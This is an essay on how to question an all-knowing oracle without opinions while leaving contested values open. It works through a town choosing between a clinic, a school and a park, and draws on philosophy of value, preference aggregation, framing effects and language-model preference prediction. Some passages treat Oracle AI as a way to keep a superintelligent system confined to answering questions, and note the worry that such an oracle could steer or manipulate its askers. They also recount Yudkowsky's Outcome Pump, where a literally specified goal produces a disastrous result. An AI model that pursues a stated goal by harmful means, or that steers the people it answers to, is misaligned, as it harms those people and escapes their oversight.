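# How to question an all-knowing oracle that has no opinions without settling contested values

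## The oracle and the asker's problem

The oracle in this thought experiment knows every fact, including what each person likes and dislikes, and always answers truthfully. It has no opinions. The asker is the person or group that words the question and then acts on the answer. Askers mostly want to know what to do, so the obvious question is which course of action is best. The oracle cannot answer that until someone says what "best" means, and people disagree about its meaning, often in ways that more information would not resolve. The asker's problem is to word a question that gets useful guidance without settling this disagreement. Philosophers of language, welfare economists and voting theorists have each worked on parts of the problem, usually without referring to an oracle.

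Suppose a town has money for one project: a clinic (A), a school (B) or a park (C). Its residents disagree about which to build, partly because they expect different results and partly because they care about different things. An oracle could quickly correct their expectations, but it is much less clear what it could do about their different values.

### The thought experiment

Lukasz Strozek's undated essay *What would you ask an Oracle?* describes an oracle that can give a factually correct answer to any question, and invites readers to choose what to ask. The oracle has no opinions, but it knows everyone else's and so can tell people what they would like and dislike. Strozek allows two limits. Some questions may be undecidable, since the world seems to be nondeterministic at very small scales and perhaps, he thinks, at large ones. Some answers may also be beyond human understanding, as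 quantum mechanics presumably was for the Neanderthals. Neither limit matters much for the town. If the number of children who will fall ill next winter is not yet determined, the residents can ask for the probabilities, and they can understand the answer.

The stipulation that the oracle has no opinions needs more care than Strozek gives it. Some philosophers hold that there are facts about what is good. If they are right, an oracle that knew every fact would know those too, and the asker could simply ask for them. The stipulation rules this out by limiting the oracle's knowledge to descriptive facts, including facts about what people value. Someone who believes in moral facts can think of the oracle as knowing everything else, and someone who denies them will think it knows everything, but both are in the same position when they word a question.

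Strozek mainly argues that a person who had every answer would still lack a goal. They would still have to choose, for example, between making a lot of money and doing something good for society. It is also hard to say what counts as good, because the merits of an action depend on how far ahead one looks. The essay's example is a charity that gave malaria nets to families in Africa and, Strozek claims, drove many local net makers out of business. Strozek offers no evidence for this, but the example works equally well as a hypothetical. It combines two problems, only one of which an oracle could solve. A donor who fails to foresee the closed workshops lacks information, and the oracle can supply the number of malaria cases prevented and businesses lost each year, as far ahead as the donor asks. The donor still has to decide how to weigh the illness against the livelihoods and how many years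 ahead to consider.

In a deliberately provocative example from the same essay, Strozek asks whether Hitler might come out as a "net positive" if goodness meant the survival of mankind. The example supposes that Hitler's atrocities led people to build safeguards that later stopped an even more destructive dictator. Strozek says explicitly that this would excuse nothing. An oracle could presumably answer the question, because once Strozek has chosen survival as the measure, the question is a causal one about a history that did not happen. Strozek notes that whether one would then kill Hitler before he came to power is a different question. A person could accept the oracle's count of survivors and still refuse to use it as a guide to action. Strozek tries to avoid these problems by asking the oracle for obvious things that humans have so far failed to discover.

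### Oracles in philosophy and in AI

Philosophers have found other uses for all-knowing answerers. In *The Paradox of the Question*, Markosian (1997) has an angel offer a conference of philosophers a truthful answer to one question of their choice. In AI, such an answerer is a design proposal. The LessWrong forum's wiki page *Oracle AI* credits the name to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and applies it to a superintelligent system that only answers questions and cannot otherwise act in the world.

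In *Re: Passive AI*, a mailing list post from December 2005, Bostrom (2005) made a case for such a machine based on what its builders would have to specify. They could tell it to find the most accurate answer it can within five seconds, using certain circuits and sources of information, and to print the result on ten pages. That looks easier than telling it to remake the world in accordance with "humanity's extrapolated volition", roughly what humanity would want if it knew more and thought better. People could then learn the consequences of various actions before taking any of them.

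Bostrom was replying to Michael Wilson, who had warned that anyone who asks an oracle for a plan of action lets it optimise reality through them. Wilson also thought it hopelessly naive to make an oracle generally available. Bostrom granted that askers would hold great power and that someone would have to restrict the right to ask, but he thought the same worry applied to any first powerful AI, whoever built it. He was also less committed than Wilson supposed, writing that "preferred option" might be too strong a phrase because he had no settled opinion.

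Under the proposal, the builder no longer has to write a full account of human values into the machine, but whoever words the questions has to face the question of values instead. LessWrong's page makes a similar distinction between a question-answerer and an advisor, a system that works out "what we ought to do", and rates the advisor as hard to build as an AI whose goals fully match human ones. Residents who ask an oracle what they ought to build are treating a question-answerer as an advisor.

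Recent work at LawZero, a nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio helps to lead, comes close to an oracle without opinions. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) adopts the design principle that a system can understand the world to any depth without preferring any particular outcome. LawZero's press release *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) calls the system "disinterested" because training never rewards it for the real-world consequences of its answers. The technical paper behind the release, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio and colleagues, 2026), concedes that its guarantees do not rule out using the predictor as part of a system that does act. That larger system's goals would have to come from outside the predictor.

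### Facts, preferences and presuppositions

A value judgement is a claim that something is good, bad, better or important, or that someone ought to do it. A descriptive question is one whose answer can be true or false without anyone choosing a standard of good and bad. Two examples are how many residents would use the clinic in its first year and what the park would cost to maintain. Two people can agree on the answers to all descriptive questions and still disagree about a value judgement.

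Preferences don't fit neatly into either category. A preference is a person's ranking of one outcome above another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats it as a particular agent's subjective comparative evaluation, and so separates it from the impersonal claim that one thing is better than another. But it is a fact that the agent makes this evaluation, and the oracle can report that fact. If a resident called Ana ranks the school above the clinic, then "Ana prefers the school" is true whether or not the school is better, and the oracle can tell the town so without taking Ana's side. Much of what the asker can hope to get from the oracle depends on this difference between reporting an evaluation and making one.

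The classic source for the idea that facts alone don't add up to a verdict, however many there are, is David Hume's *Treatise*. Hume remarks that moral writers move from statements joined by "is" to conclusions joined by "ought" without ever explaining the step. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy*, the dominant reading in the twentieth century was that no evaluative conclusion follows validly from purely factual premises, a thesis that R. M. Hare and others call "Hume's Law". Scholars still dispute whether Hume meant this. Some take Hume to be saying only that people first discover virtue and vice through feelings of approval and disapproval, after which they may well reason from facts to moral conclusions. Francis Snare has observed that on the dominant reading Hume has to assume, without argument, that no purely factual proposition is itself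 evaluative. On either reading, getting from the oracle's predictions to "build the clinic" takes either a premise that connects the predictions with what matters or a sentiment that responds to them, and an oracle without opinions supplies neither.

Ludwig Wittgenstein came close to describing this oracle in a talk to the Heretics, a Cambridge society, which the LWP's Blog dates to 17 November 1929. In the printed text, Wittgenstein (1965), *Lecture on Ethics*, an omniscient person knows the movements of all bodies and the states of mind of every human being who ever lived, and writes everything down in a big book. Wittgenstein argued that the book would contain no ethical judgement and nothing that logically implied one. It would describe a murder on the same level as the fall of a stone. It could also record the rage of people who heard about the murder, as another fact.

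The book would, however, contain every *relative* judgement of value, which measures a thing against a goal somebody has already fixed. On Wittgenstein's account, calling a road the right way to Grantchester just means that a traveller who wants to get there in the shortest time has to take it. Wittgenstein also concluded that talk of absolute value is nonsense, and many philosophers would disagree. The asker can use the distinction without settling that dispute. A question about what is "best" becomes descriptive once it specifies a goal. For example, the big book would contain the answer to "Which project would prevent the most deaths before today's children are grown?"

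Without the goal, the question takes for granted a standard that the asker has not chosen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions* reports a definition from the logicians Belnap and Steel, who hold that a question presupposes a statement if and only if the question can have a true answer only when that statement is true. "Who was the President of the USA in 1978?" presupposes that the country had exactly one President that year. A reply that denies a presupposition is a corrective answer, and most theorists do not count it as a direct answer at all. "Which project is best for the town?" presupposes that one of the projects is best, and hence that some standard makes it so. An oracle with no standard of its own cannot accept that presupposition. The most it can truthfully give is a corrective answer: the clinic leads by one measure, the park leads by another, and the asker has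 not picked a measure.

### How a value judgement gets forced

The asker can introduce a value judgement by choosing a goal, by asking the oracle for a ranking, or by using words that imply an unstated standard.

The choice of a goal is the most visible of these. When the residents ask what they should build, the oracle can't answer until somebody decides whether health or schooling matters more, or settles on some mixture of the two, so the residents end up having the argument they had hoped the oracle would spare them.

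Suppose instead that they avoid the word "best" and ask for the most important consequences of each project. The consequences are matters of fact, but their importance is not. Wittgenstein makes this point about the big book, in which no proposition is important or trivial in any absolute sense. A limit on length raises the same problem less visibly. The ten-page print-out that Bostrom imagined could not hold everything that would follow from building a school, so the oracle needs some way to choose which consequences to include. Accuracy is not enough to decide this, since ten pages of trivia can be accurate. Unless the asker supplies a rule of selection, the oracle has no basis for preferring one page of truths to another.

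Concealed standards are harder to catch because the question can sound purely statistical, and the asker may never notice having chosen a standard. "Which project would do the least harm?" has an answer only after someone has decided whether a child's longer walk to school is a harm, and how many such walks equal a broken leg. The phrase "net positive" in Strozek's essay has the same problem. "Net" implies that someone has added up gains and losses in a common unit, but the phrase doesn't specify the unit.

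Fixing one problem with a question tends to create another. If residents remove the word "harm" and ask for a complete list of effects, the list will be too long to read. If they then ask for a shorter list, they are again asking the oracle to rank the effects.

### Routes open to the asker

The simplest approach is to remove the value words from the question and ask only what would happen under each project. If those predictions don't help the town decide, the residents can ask what each of them prefers, which is a fact the oracle knows, and then look for a rule that combines their preferences into one answer. Instead of asking about the choice itself, they might ask for knowledge that would be useful whatever their goals turned out to be, or ask the oracle which question to ask. A more demanding question is what people would want after they had learned more and thought for longer. In every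 case, hearing the answer may change what the residents do or want.

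## Removing value words from the question

The residents would naturally ask, "Which building is best for the town?" To turn this into a question the oracle can answer, they can first mark each value word. Then they can test the whole question by asking whether two people who agreed on every descriptive fact could still dispute the answer. If so, the residents rewrite the question and test it again.

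### Marking and testing

"Best" is the obvious word to mark. Such a word can often be replaced with a goal, as "right" was in Wittgenstein's example of the road to Grantchester. Some value words are hard to replace, and two examples from the same lecture show how to identify them. A tennis player who is told that they play badly can reply that they don't want to play any better, and the critic will accept this. If a liar gives the same reply, the critic will say that they ought to want to behave better. So if the residents would accept "I don't care about that" as an answer, the word judges something by an optional goal, and they can name that goal instead. If the reply would make them indignant, replacing the word will probably change what the question is about.

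"For the town" needs a mark too, because it leaves open whether people who move there in ten years count. Even "building" causes trouble, because taken literally it rules out the park.

The test catches standards that are easy to miss when marking words. Two residents could agree that the town has two doctors and a nine-day wait and still disagree about whether that is enough, so "Does the town have enough doctors?" fails, even though it sounds like a request for a statistic. "How long is the wait?" passes. A question can also fail just because a word is vague, without any value judgement. People can agree on every distance and still dispute whether a site is "central". In both cases, the remedy is for the asker to say what they mean by the word.

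A more serious weakness is that the residents must already know which facts are descriptive to use the test. Pekka Väyrynen's *Thick Ethical Concepts*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, concedes that a neutral definition may be little more than a big list of terms that people generally put on the "is" side of the "is"/"ought" line. Such a list is good enough for waiting times and rents. The residents can also ask the oracle to predict whether any two of them would still disagree after accepting a given list of facts.

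### Prediction, goal or attitude

A question that fails the test can be rewritten to ask for a prediction, the means to a stated goal, or a report of people's attitudes. Questions about the past can be rewritten in the same way. Suppose the town's tannery closed forty years ago and the residents still argue about whether the closure was a net good.

| Rewriting | The choice of project | The closure of the tannery |
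|---|---|---|
| Prediction | What happens to waiting times, exam results and rents over twenty years if the town builds each one? | How would jobs and the state of the river have differed if the tannery had stayed open? |
| Stated goal | Which project would most reduce deaths before the age of 70? | Did the closure raise or lower residents' average income over forty years? |
| Attitudes | Which residents would object to each project, and to what? | Which residents, then or now, would undo the closure if they could? |

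The oracle can answer all of these questions once the residents have settled a few details, but those details affect the answers. The residents choose what to have it predict, and a list of waiting times, exam results and rents leaves out whether the new building will hide the church. The tannery question also has to specify how the tannery would have stayed open, because a subsidy, a better owner and a weaker pollution law would each have led to a different forty years. People who mourn the tannery will tend to imagine the better owner, while those who don't will tend to imagine the subsidy.

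Stating the goal makes the value judgement visible to everyone. In a passage quoted by Alexandrova (2018) in *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, John Stuart Mill wrote that the scientific reasoner's only job is to show which means best achieve an end, and that science alone cannot decide whether anyone ought to pursue it. Similarly, the residents may well go on arguing about whether early deaths matter more than exam results, but they will no longer confuse that argument with one about what the clinic would do.

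A question about attitudes has to specify whose attitudes, and towards what, which takes more care than the table suggests. For the tannery, the list of people might include former workers who have since died, and residents who were born only because their parents met after the closure and who presumably would not undo it. The answer identifies who minds the closure without settling whether they are right to mind. None of the rewritten questions is about whether the closure was a net good, so a resident who wants that verdict will have to work it out from the answers.

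### What a stated goal leaves out

A town that wants fewer traffic deaths might ask what would reduce them most, and the true answer may be to ban traffic. Hardly anyone wants that, but people who state a goal rarely list the things they take for granted. *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (Yudkowsky, 2007) illustrates this with an imaginary device, the Outcome Pump, which keeps resetting time until a specified outcome occurs. Its owner, who uses a wheelchair, sees their mother trapped in a burning building. The device doesn't understand English, so the owner sets it to make a reset less likely the further she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and hurls her into the air. If the owner adds a rule against explosions, the mother falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck.

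Yudkowsky argues that the wish sounds safe because a human rescuer would never consider the plans that make it dangerous. Some early biologists made a similar mistake. They expected selection for small populations to make animals restrain their breeding, but when experimenters tried it in the laboratory, the result was cannibalism. Adding more rules doesn't solve the problem, because the owner also cares whether their mother is burned or terrified, and whether the family dog dies fetching help. Yudkowsky concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

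In a 2024 note, Yudkowsky explains that the essay is about how complex human values are, and was never meant to show that a machine could not understand them. The oracle, for example, knows that the residents would hate a traffic ban, but it names one anyway because they asked only about deaths.

The town is safer than the owner of the Outcome Pump in one respect. An oracle only answers questions, so the residents can reject the traffic ban and ask again. That protects them from plans whose faults they can see, but they may not see the faults in a plan with four hundred steps. They can also restrict the options by asking only about the clinic, the school and the park. The oracle then can't propose a traffic ban, but it also won't mention a pedestrian crossing, even if one would save more lives than any of the three.

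A better remedy is to add a second request: "For each plan, list every side effect that any resident would count as a loss, and say who would." This request is descriptive, because the oracle knows what each resident would count as a loss. The residents only need to refer to their values and don't have to spell them out, as the owner of the Outcome Pump had to do for the device.

Physical size is a poor guide to which side effects people mind. The residents may care more about one felled oak than about a hundred tonnes of concrete. A physical limit may also be hard to define. In the forum thread *Safe questions to ask an Oracle?*, one participant proposed telling an AI to use no more than 100 kWh of energy in answering. Others objected that even a tiny action eventually influences the world by more than that, and that no clear boundary separates such influence from deliberate manipulation.

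Another participant in the thread kept the word "should" but told the oracle to define it by "my own normative values". This is the shortest way to include everything the asker forgot to mention. It might work for one person whose values are settled enough to yield an answer, but a hundred residents have no single set of values that "my own" could refer to.

The residents still have plenty to decide once they have the list of losses. They have to judge how much each loss matters, since with a hundred residents every project will probably cause some. They also need a baseline for measuring losses, since people who were promised a park may count its absence as a loss. Finally, they have to decide whether to count losses to outsiders. If the clinic would draw the only nurse away from the next village, and no resident minds, the list will omit that loss.

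### Words that describe and evaluate at once

"Cruel", "healthy" and "poverty" are harder to replace than "best" because they describe a thing and also seem to judge it. Philosophers call such words "thick", Bernard Williams's term, and contrast them with "thin" words such as "good" and "wrong", which describe little.

Williams and Hilary Putnam held that nobody can split a thick concept into a neutral description and a separate evaluation. Väyrynen sets out the best-known argument for this view, by John McDowell. If "cruel" were a neutral description with disapproval added, an outsider who didn't grasp the disapproval could learn the description and sort new cases as everyone else does. McDowell thinks the outsider would fail, because one has to understand why people mind cruelty to see what cruel acts have in common.

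R. M. Hare, Simon Blackburn, and Elstein and Hurka all think the two parts can be separated, at least in principle. Stephan Burton offers one reply to McDowell's argument. He takes "selfish" to mean roughly "bad in a certain way because of some particular instance of putting oneself first". The evaluation then helps to determine which acts count as selfish, so the outsider would fail, as McDowell argues, even though the parts are distinct.

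The word "lewd" also seems to favour separating description from evaluation. Someone who rejects the sexual morality behind the word can agree that an act is an overt sexual display and refuse to condemn it. This is a problem for Philippa Foot, who argued that an evaluation can follow from a description because anyone who admits that a remark causes offence by showing a lack of respect has to admit that it is rude. By the same reasoning, anyone who recognises an overt sexual display would have to condemn it. This objection to Foot isn't decisive because, as Väyrynen notes, a person may refuse to call a dried plum a prune even though it is one.

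The oracle can help without settling whether "cruel" has a neutral equivalent, because which residents would call an act cruel is a matter of fact. Suppose the school would displace a day centre for the elderly. The oracle might report that 40 residents would call this cruel and 60 would not. But a resident who wanted to know whether it really was cruel could fairly complain that the question had changed.

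The difficulty with "healthy" is more often that it has several measures, which can conflict. A new clinic might prevent deaths but raise the number of residents with a diagnosed illness, simply because doctors would find more of it. "Poverty" has the same problem. The school might lift every resident above a fixed income line yet increase the number living below half the town's median income.

Alexandrova calls a scientific claim of this sort "mixed", because it is an empirical claim about a cause or a correlation, but the definition of at least one of its variables presupposes a value judgement. One example is the claim that long commutes are correlated with lower well-being. Some psychologists measure well-being as the balance of positive over negative emotions, others as satisfaction with life and others as flourishing, and the choice of measure depends partly on a judgement about what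 is good for people. That choice limits what they can find. Psychologists who use a life-satisfaction questionnaire, for instance, could not discover that a constant complainer's life was going well.

The obvious fix, which Alexandrova derives from the philosopher Ernest Nagel, is to move the definition into an if-clause: "If well-being is life satisfaction, the park would raise it most." Alexandrova objects that this only shifts the value judgement to another stage. Someone still has to choose the definition, communities disagree about theirs, and no one can study all of them. Similar choices recur throughout the research, such as what counts as healthy parental involvement. Researchers who know what happens to orphans in institutions have also learned something about what is good for children, and a strict division between facts and values would waste that knowledge.

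Peters (2020), in *Values in science*, defends the if-clause. Researchers could avoid relying on their own values by using the definition that most of the community accepts, or by reporting how many people hold each definition. They could also tell whoever chooses the definitions what they have learned about children.

In the oracle's case, Peters is right on most of these points. The oracle can work through every definition that any resident holds, which no research team could do. But choosing the majority's definition is still a decision, and the minority can object to it. Alexandrova's point about learning also still holds. If knowing the facts improves people's judgement of what is good, the residents have to do that learning themselves, because the oracle knows all the facts but makes no such judgements.

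Alexandrova also recommends checking whether a result holds under every definition in dispute. If the clinic raises well-being most by all three of the psychologists' measures, the residents don't need to choose a measure. If it doesn't, Alexandrova would put the choice to public deliberation. She cites the UK's Office for National Statistics, which consulted the public between 2010 and 2012 on its proposed measures of well-being.

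### The risk of error and the choice of categories

There is an old argument that no one can answer even a carefully worded question without making value judgements. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, starts from the premise that evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis. A scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner would demand much more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. He argues that scientists can't avoid this judgement by reporting only a probability, because reporting that the probability is *p* means accepting the hypothesis that it is *p*.

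The oracle escapes the argument from inductive risk because it never has to decide whether the evidence is strong enough. It knows the facts, and where the future is still open, it knows the exact chances. Dressel (2022), in *Inductive Risk*, considers a "perfect scientist" who reasons ideally under uncertainty. Dressel concludes that the argument does not show that this scientist must make value judgements in a way that undermines the ideal of value-free science, though in some cases the scientist should use values. If that is right, an oracle that faces no uncertainty about the evidence has even less need to make value judgements.

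Rudner's problem remains, but it now falls to the residents. If the oracle reports that the clinic's roof has a 1 in 2,000 chance of failing each year, they must decide whether that is low enough. Asking whether the roof is "safe" would leave that decision to the oracle.

Knowing every fact also doesn't determine which categories to use in describing the world. Rudner touches on this in discussing a dispute between the philosophers Rudolf Carnap and W. V. Quine. Carnap had treated the choice of a language for science as a practical question, which Rudner took to mean a question of value. *Ontological Choices and the Value-Free Ideal* (Ludwig 2015) gives a simpler example. Suppose the San Diego Zoo keeps Bengal and Sumatran tigers. It has one species of tiger if a species is a population whose members can produce fertile offspring together, and two if a species is the smallest distinguishable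 group with a shared ancestry. An oracle that knew everything about the tigers would still need to know which definition of species the asker meant.

According to Ludwig, some metaphysicians believe that the world has a single correct set of categories, but they usually confine this claim to the fundamental sciences and don't extend it to biology or psychology. An omniscient oracle would know such categories if they existed, but the town's questions mostly fall outside the fundamental sciences. Whether the clinic would reduce depression, for example, depends partly on whether grief after a death counts as depression. The oracle might count 12 cases if it does and 7 if it doesn't, and the five bereaved residents have a stake in which definition is used.

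Ludwig argues that values often influence such choices, but they need not. For example, biologists have separated mosquitoes that look alike into different species because doing so explained where malaria occurred in Europe. The residents can ask for the figures under each category and argue about the categories only if the choice between them would change their decision.

### If there are moral facts

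This rewriting assumes that the oracle knows only descriptive facts. If moral realists are right that some things are good or bad whatever anyone thinks, and the oracle knows these moral facts too, it can answer "Which project is best?" directly without having opinions. It would report that the school is best just as it would report that the school is the most expensive.

Non-cognitivists think that a word like "best" mainly expresses an attitude, such as approval, and that attitudes are neither true nor false. On their view, a question about what is best is empty when put to an oracle that approves of nothing. Relativists would call the question incomplete and say the oracle could answer it once the asker supplied a standard.

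In his lecture, Wittgenstein argues against absolute value. He says the absolutely right road would be one that everybody who saw it would, by logical necessity, have to take or be ashamed of not taking, and he thinks no state of affairs has such power over people. That seems true, but a realist has little reason to accept such a demanding standard. If a resident knew that the school was best and voted for the park without shame, the school would still be best.

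The gap between "is" and "ought" doesn't refute realism either. Alexandrova quotes Elizabeth Anderson's observation that scientific theories don't follow logically from the evidence any more than value judgements follow from facts. Few people conclude from this that no scientific theory is true. The comparison gives realism only limited support, though, because failed predictions can count against a theory, while it is much less clear what could count against a moral claim once all the descriptive facts are known.

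The residents can start by asking "Which project is best?" without settling this first. If the oracle names one, they have their answer, though they may still have to persuade each other to act on it. If it replies that they have not specified a standard, they can go on to the reworded questions. But they should not take that reply as proof that there are no moral facts unless they know that the oracle's knowledge extends beyond descriptive facts.

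## Asking what people prefer

Residents who can't agree on what would be best for the town may ask what sounds like an easier question, "What do people here want?" This question fails the test for descriptive wording until the asker has made several choices. The oracle knows what everyone prefers, but two residents who read the complete record of those preferences could still answer differently if only one of them counted the children.

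### What the question leaves open

"People" could mean the town's 80 adults or all 100 residents. A four-year-old may want swings more than any adult wants a clinic, and the asker has to decide whether that counts. Future residents are harder to deal with, because the choice of project affects who they will be. A school would attract families and a clinic would attract retired people, and each group would be glad of the project that drew them. People in the next village might use the clinic too. Even animals have preferences of a kind. If herons nest on the site for the school, the oracle knows that they would avoid the builders. But no heron ranks the three projects, so someone would have to decide whether and how to count its aversion as a vote.

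Preferences also change over time. Ana, who ranks the school above the clinic, has a six-year-old daughter. In fifteen years Ana will have no child at school and may well put the clinic first. The building will last for decades, which is a reason to consider what residents will want later, but today's residents are paying for it.

If the residents ask only about the clinic, the school and the park, they won't learn that most of them would rather have a swimming pool. Adding an option can also change how people rank the others. In what psychologists call the attraction effect, a second plan for the school that costs the same but has fewer classrooms can make the original plan look better compared with the clinic. People's ranking of the buildings can also differ from their ranking of what the buildings would provide. Ben, another resident, prefers the clinic to the park because he expects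 the clinic to have a dentist. It won't have one, and without a dentist he would rather have the park.

Ben also says he would walk in the park every day, yet he hasn't used the riverside path in ten years. Economists often infer preferences from choices, since saying something doesn't commit a person to doing it. But choices depend on beliefs and money as well as preferences. A resident who never sees a doctor may dislike doctors or may be unable to afford the bus. The oracle can report what Ben says, what he does and why the two differ, but the asker has to choose whether to call his words or his actions his preference.

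The asker also has to decide whether strength of feeling counts. Suppose 55 residents slightly prefer the park to the clinic, while the other 45 would each give up a month's income to get the clinic. The park wins a simple count, but the clinic may win if preferences are weighted by strength. Income is a poor measure of strength because a month's pay means less to a rich resident than to a poor one, and the asker would have to justify any other scale for comparing people too.

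### Wishes about other people's lives

Some residents have preferences about their neighbours' lives. A retired teacher wants the school for the children's sake. One man wants the town to reject the clinic because his former business partner would run it. The asker has to decide whether the oracle should count such wishes.

The economist John Harsanyi defended a preference-based utilitarianism. *Individual preferences and social justice* quotes his view that "social utility is defined in terms of people's personal preferences." But in his chapter of *Utilitarianism and beyond*, edited by Sen and Williams (1982), he excluded preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He argued that utilitarians care about other people's preferences out of general goodwill, and that goodwill towards one person can't oblige anyone to help that person hurt another. In *Laundering preferences*,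 Goodin (2010) argues that someone who looks only at how much satisfaction each outcome produces can't distinguish feeding a starving person from indulging that person's sadism. "Laundering" means filtering out the objectionable preferences before counting the rest.

It is hard to decide which preferences to filter out. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, discusses "external" preferences, which concern other people's lives, and personal preferences that rest on external ones. For example, a resident may want quiet on his own walks in the park because he dislikes the newcomers' children. Kind wishes can also lead to one person's needs being counted several times. If five friends want the clinic because a neighbour is ill, her need counts six times, while the need of an equally ill resident without friends counts once. Excluding every wish about other people's lives would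 fix this, and the oracle could do it without judging anyone's motives. But this would also exclude Ana's wish for her daughter to have a good school, and with it much of the support for the school.

Critics of such filters rightly object that leaving preferences out is itself a value judgement. A rule against malice, for example, requires someone to decide which wishes are malicious, and calling a wish malicious evaluates it as well as describing it. The man who opposes the clinic may say he is protecting the town from a swindler. Counting every preference isn't neutral either, because it gives a grudge the same standing as an illness. The asker can at least make the judgement openly by requesting the result both with and without the disputed wishes.

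### When the wording changes the preference

Even an asker who has settled all this may find no single preference to report. Psychologists have shown that people's choices depend on framing, or how the options are described. In the classic experiment, reported in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students to imagine that a disease was expected to kill 600 people. A group of 152 chose between saving 200 people for certain and a gamble with a one-third probability of saving all 600 and a two-thirds probability of saving nobody, and 72% chose the certain option. A second group, of 155, chose between the same options described in terms of deaths. Either 400 people would die for certain, or there was a one-third probability that nobody would die and a two-thirds probability that all 600 would. Only 22% chose the certain option.

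The options are the same in both versions, since saving 200 out of 600 means losing 400. The gamble also saves 200 people on average. If the two groups were alike, at least half of such people would choose differently depending on the version they read, since 72 minus 22 is 50. One reply is that readers may take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, in which case the two versions don't describe quite the same choice. That reading might explain some of the switching, and the oracle would know how each reader understood the words.

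Suppose the clinic's supporters tell the town that 97 of its 100 residents would survive the next decade with the clinic, while its opponents say that three would die even with it. Tom, a resident, accepts the clinic after hearing the supporters' description and rejects it after hearing the opponents'. The oracle knows both responses, so it has two answers to whether Tom wants the clinic until the asker specifies which description to use.

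Tom may have a settled preference that one of the descriptions distorts. Or he may have had no preference until someone asked, and then made one up from whatever the question brought to mind, which psychologists call a constructed preference. If his preference is settled, the oracle can report it and identify the misleading description. If it is constructed, the question "What does Tom want?" falsely presupposes that he has a preference independent of the wording. The oracle can then only correct the question by answering that he would accept the clinic under one description and reject it under the other.

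The residents would do better to ask how many of them would make the same choice under every wording that both sides accept as accurate. If they picked one wording and called it neutral, the losing side would probably dispute that. If 55 of the 100 would choose the school each time, the school has a majority whatever Tom really wants.

### Preferences shaped by hardship

The residents of the town's poorest street might rank the clinic last because they have gone without a doctor for so long that they no longer think to want one. Philosophers call such preferences adaptive. Breakey explains in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* that people typically form them by scaling back their desires to fit what is probable or at least possible. Jon Elster's example is the fox in the fable, who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour.

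Elster objects that adaptive preferences are not autonomous. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and Adaptive Preferences*, agrees but finds Elster's explanation lacking. Colburn argues that these preferences lack autonomy because adaptation influences people covertly, through causes they are necessarily unaware of.

Martha Nussbaum and Amartya Sen worry more that adaptation conceals deprivation. In *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, Nussbaum (2001) describes badly malnourished women in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, India, who had no reliable supply of clean water. They apparently felt no anger about this until a government programme encouraged them to see their situation differently. If asked beforehand what they wanted, they would presumably have said little about water. Nussbaum therefore judges how well people live partly by a list of things that everyone should be able to do and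 be, whether or not they ask for them.

Many people find this paternalistic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* (2002) defines paternalism as interfering with people against their will on the grounds that it will benefit or protect them. Theorists who want to keep preferences as their measure often deal with adaptation by counting only desires that meet stricter conditions. In *Well-being, preference formation and the danger of paternalism*, Mozaffar Qizilbash warns that this makes policies more likely to override what people actually want. Terlazzo (2014), in *The perfectionism of Nussbaum's adaptive preferences*, criticises Nussbaum's account as perfectionist, meaning it relies on a particular view of a good human life.

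If the town builds a clinic that the poorest street doesn't want, it spends the residents' money, but it isn't obviously interfering with them, since nobody has to use the clinic. Compulsory check-ups would be a clearer case of interference. Yet if the town accepts the street's ranking without question, the people who have had the least will again get less, because they have learned not to ask for more.

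The oracle can say how the street's residents would rank the projects if they had grown up near a doctor, but not which ranking to use. It also can't correct for adaptation in general without a rule for recognising it, because almost every preference is a response to circumstances. Someone who gives up hope of being a concert pianist and comes to love teaching has adapted too, and few people would want to undo that.

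### Wording the request

The best wording states each of these choices. The residents might ask, "Which would each adult living here today put first, the clinic, the school or the park, if someone asked them this week in the words on the ballot? Count all their reasons, including wishes about other people, and ignore how strongly they feel."

If they can't agree on those settings, they can ask for the results under several different ones and see which changes matter. The oracle might reply with the table below. It counts only first choices, which is a crude way to combine preferences but enough to show the idea.

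| Specification | Clinic | School | Park |
|---|---|---|---|
| As worded above | 30 | 34 | 16 |
| Adding the 20 children | 32 | 38 | 30 |
| Judging by how adults spend their time and money | 29 | 33 | 18 |
| The same adults' preferences in fifteen years | 38 | 25 | 17 |
| Leaving out wishes about other people's lives | 39 | 19 | 22 |

The school leads in the first three rows, so the residents don't need to settle whether to include children or trust words over behaviour. They still have to decide whether later preferences matter more than present ones, and whether a parent's wish for a child should count. Both questions are narrower than "What do people want?", though neither is a question of fact.

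Changing one setting at a time can miss combinations that matter. Six settings with two values each give 64 specifications, and the oracle can check them all. Someone could still rig the result by choosing which specifications to include, so each side should be free to add its own.

### How well AI systems predict preferences

No existing system knows everyone's preferences, but researchers have tried to predict them with language models. They usually give a model one person's earlier answers and tell it to answer new questions as that person would. The result is often called a digital twin.

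Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) made the best-known early attempt. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, they used an AI voice interviewer to hold two-hour interviews with 1,052 US adults, then simulated each person's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) gives the original result as 85% of the accuracy with which participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later, compared with about 70% for simulations based only on demographic facts such as age and sex.

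The current version of the study reruns the simulations with Claude Opus 5.5, a model from Anthropic, and reports the share of answers that match exactly.

| Method of predicting a person's answer | Matches |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| Always choosing the sample's most common answer | 59.3% |
| Simulation from demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% |
| Simulation from the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
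| The person's own answer two weeks later | 79.5% |

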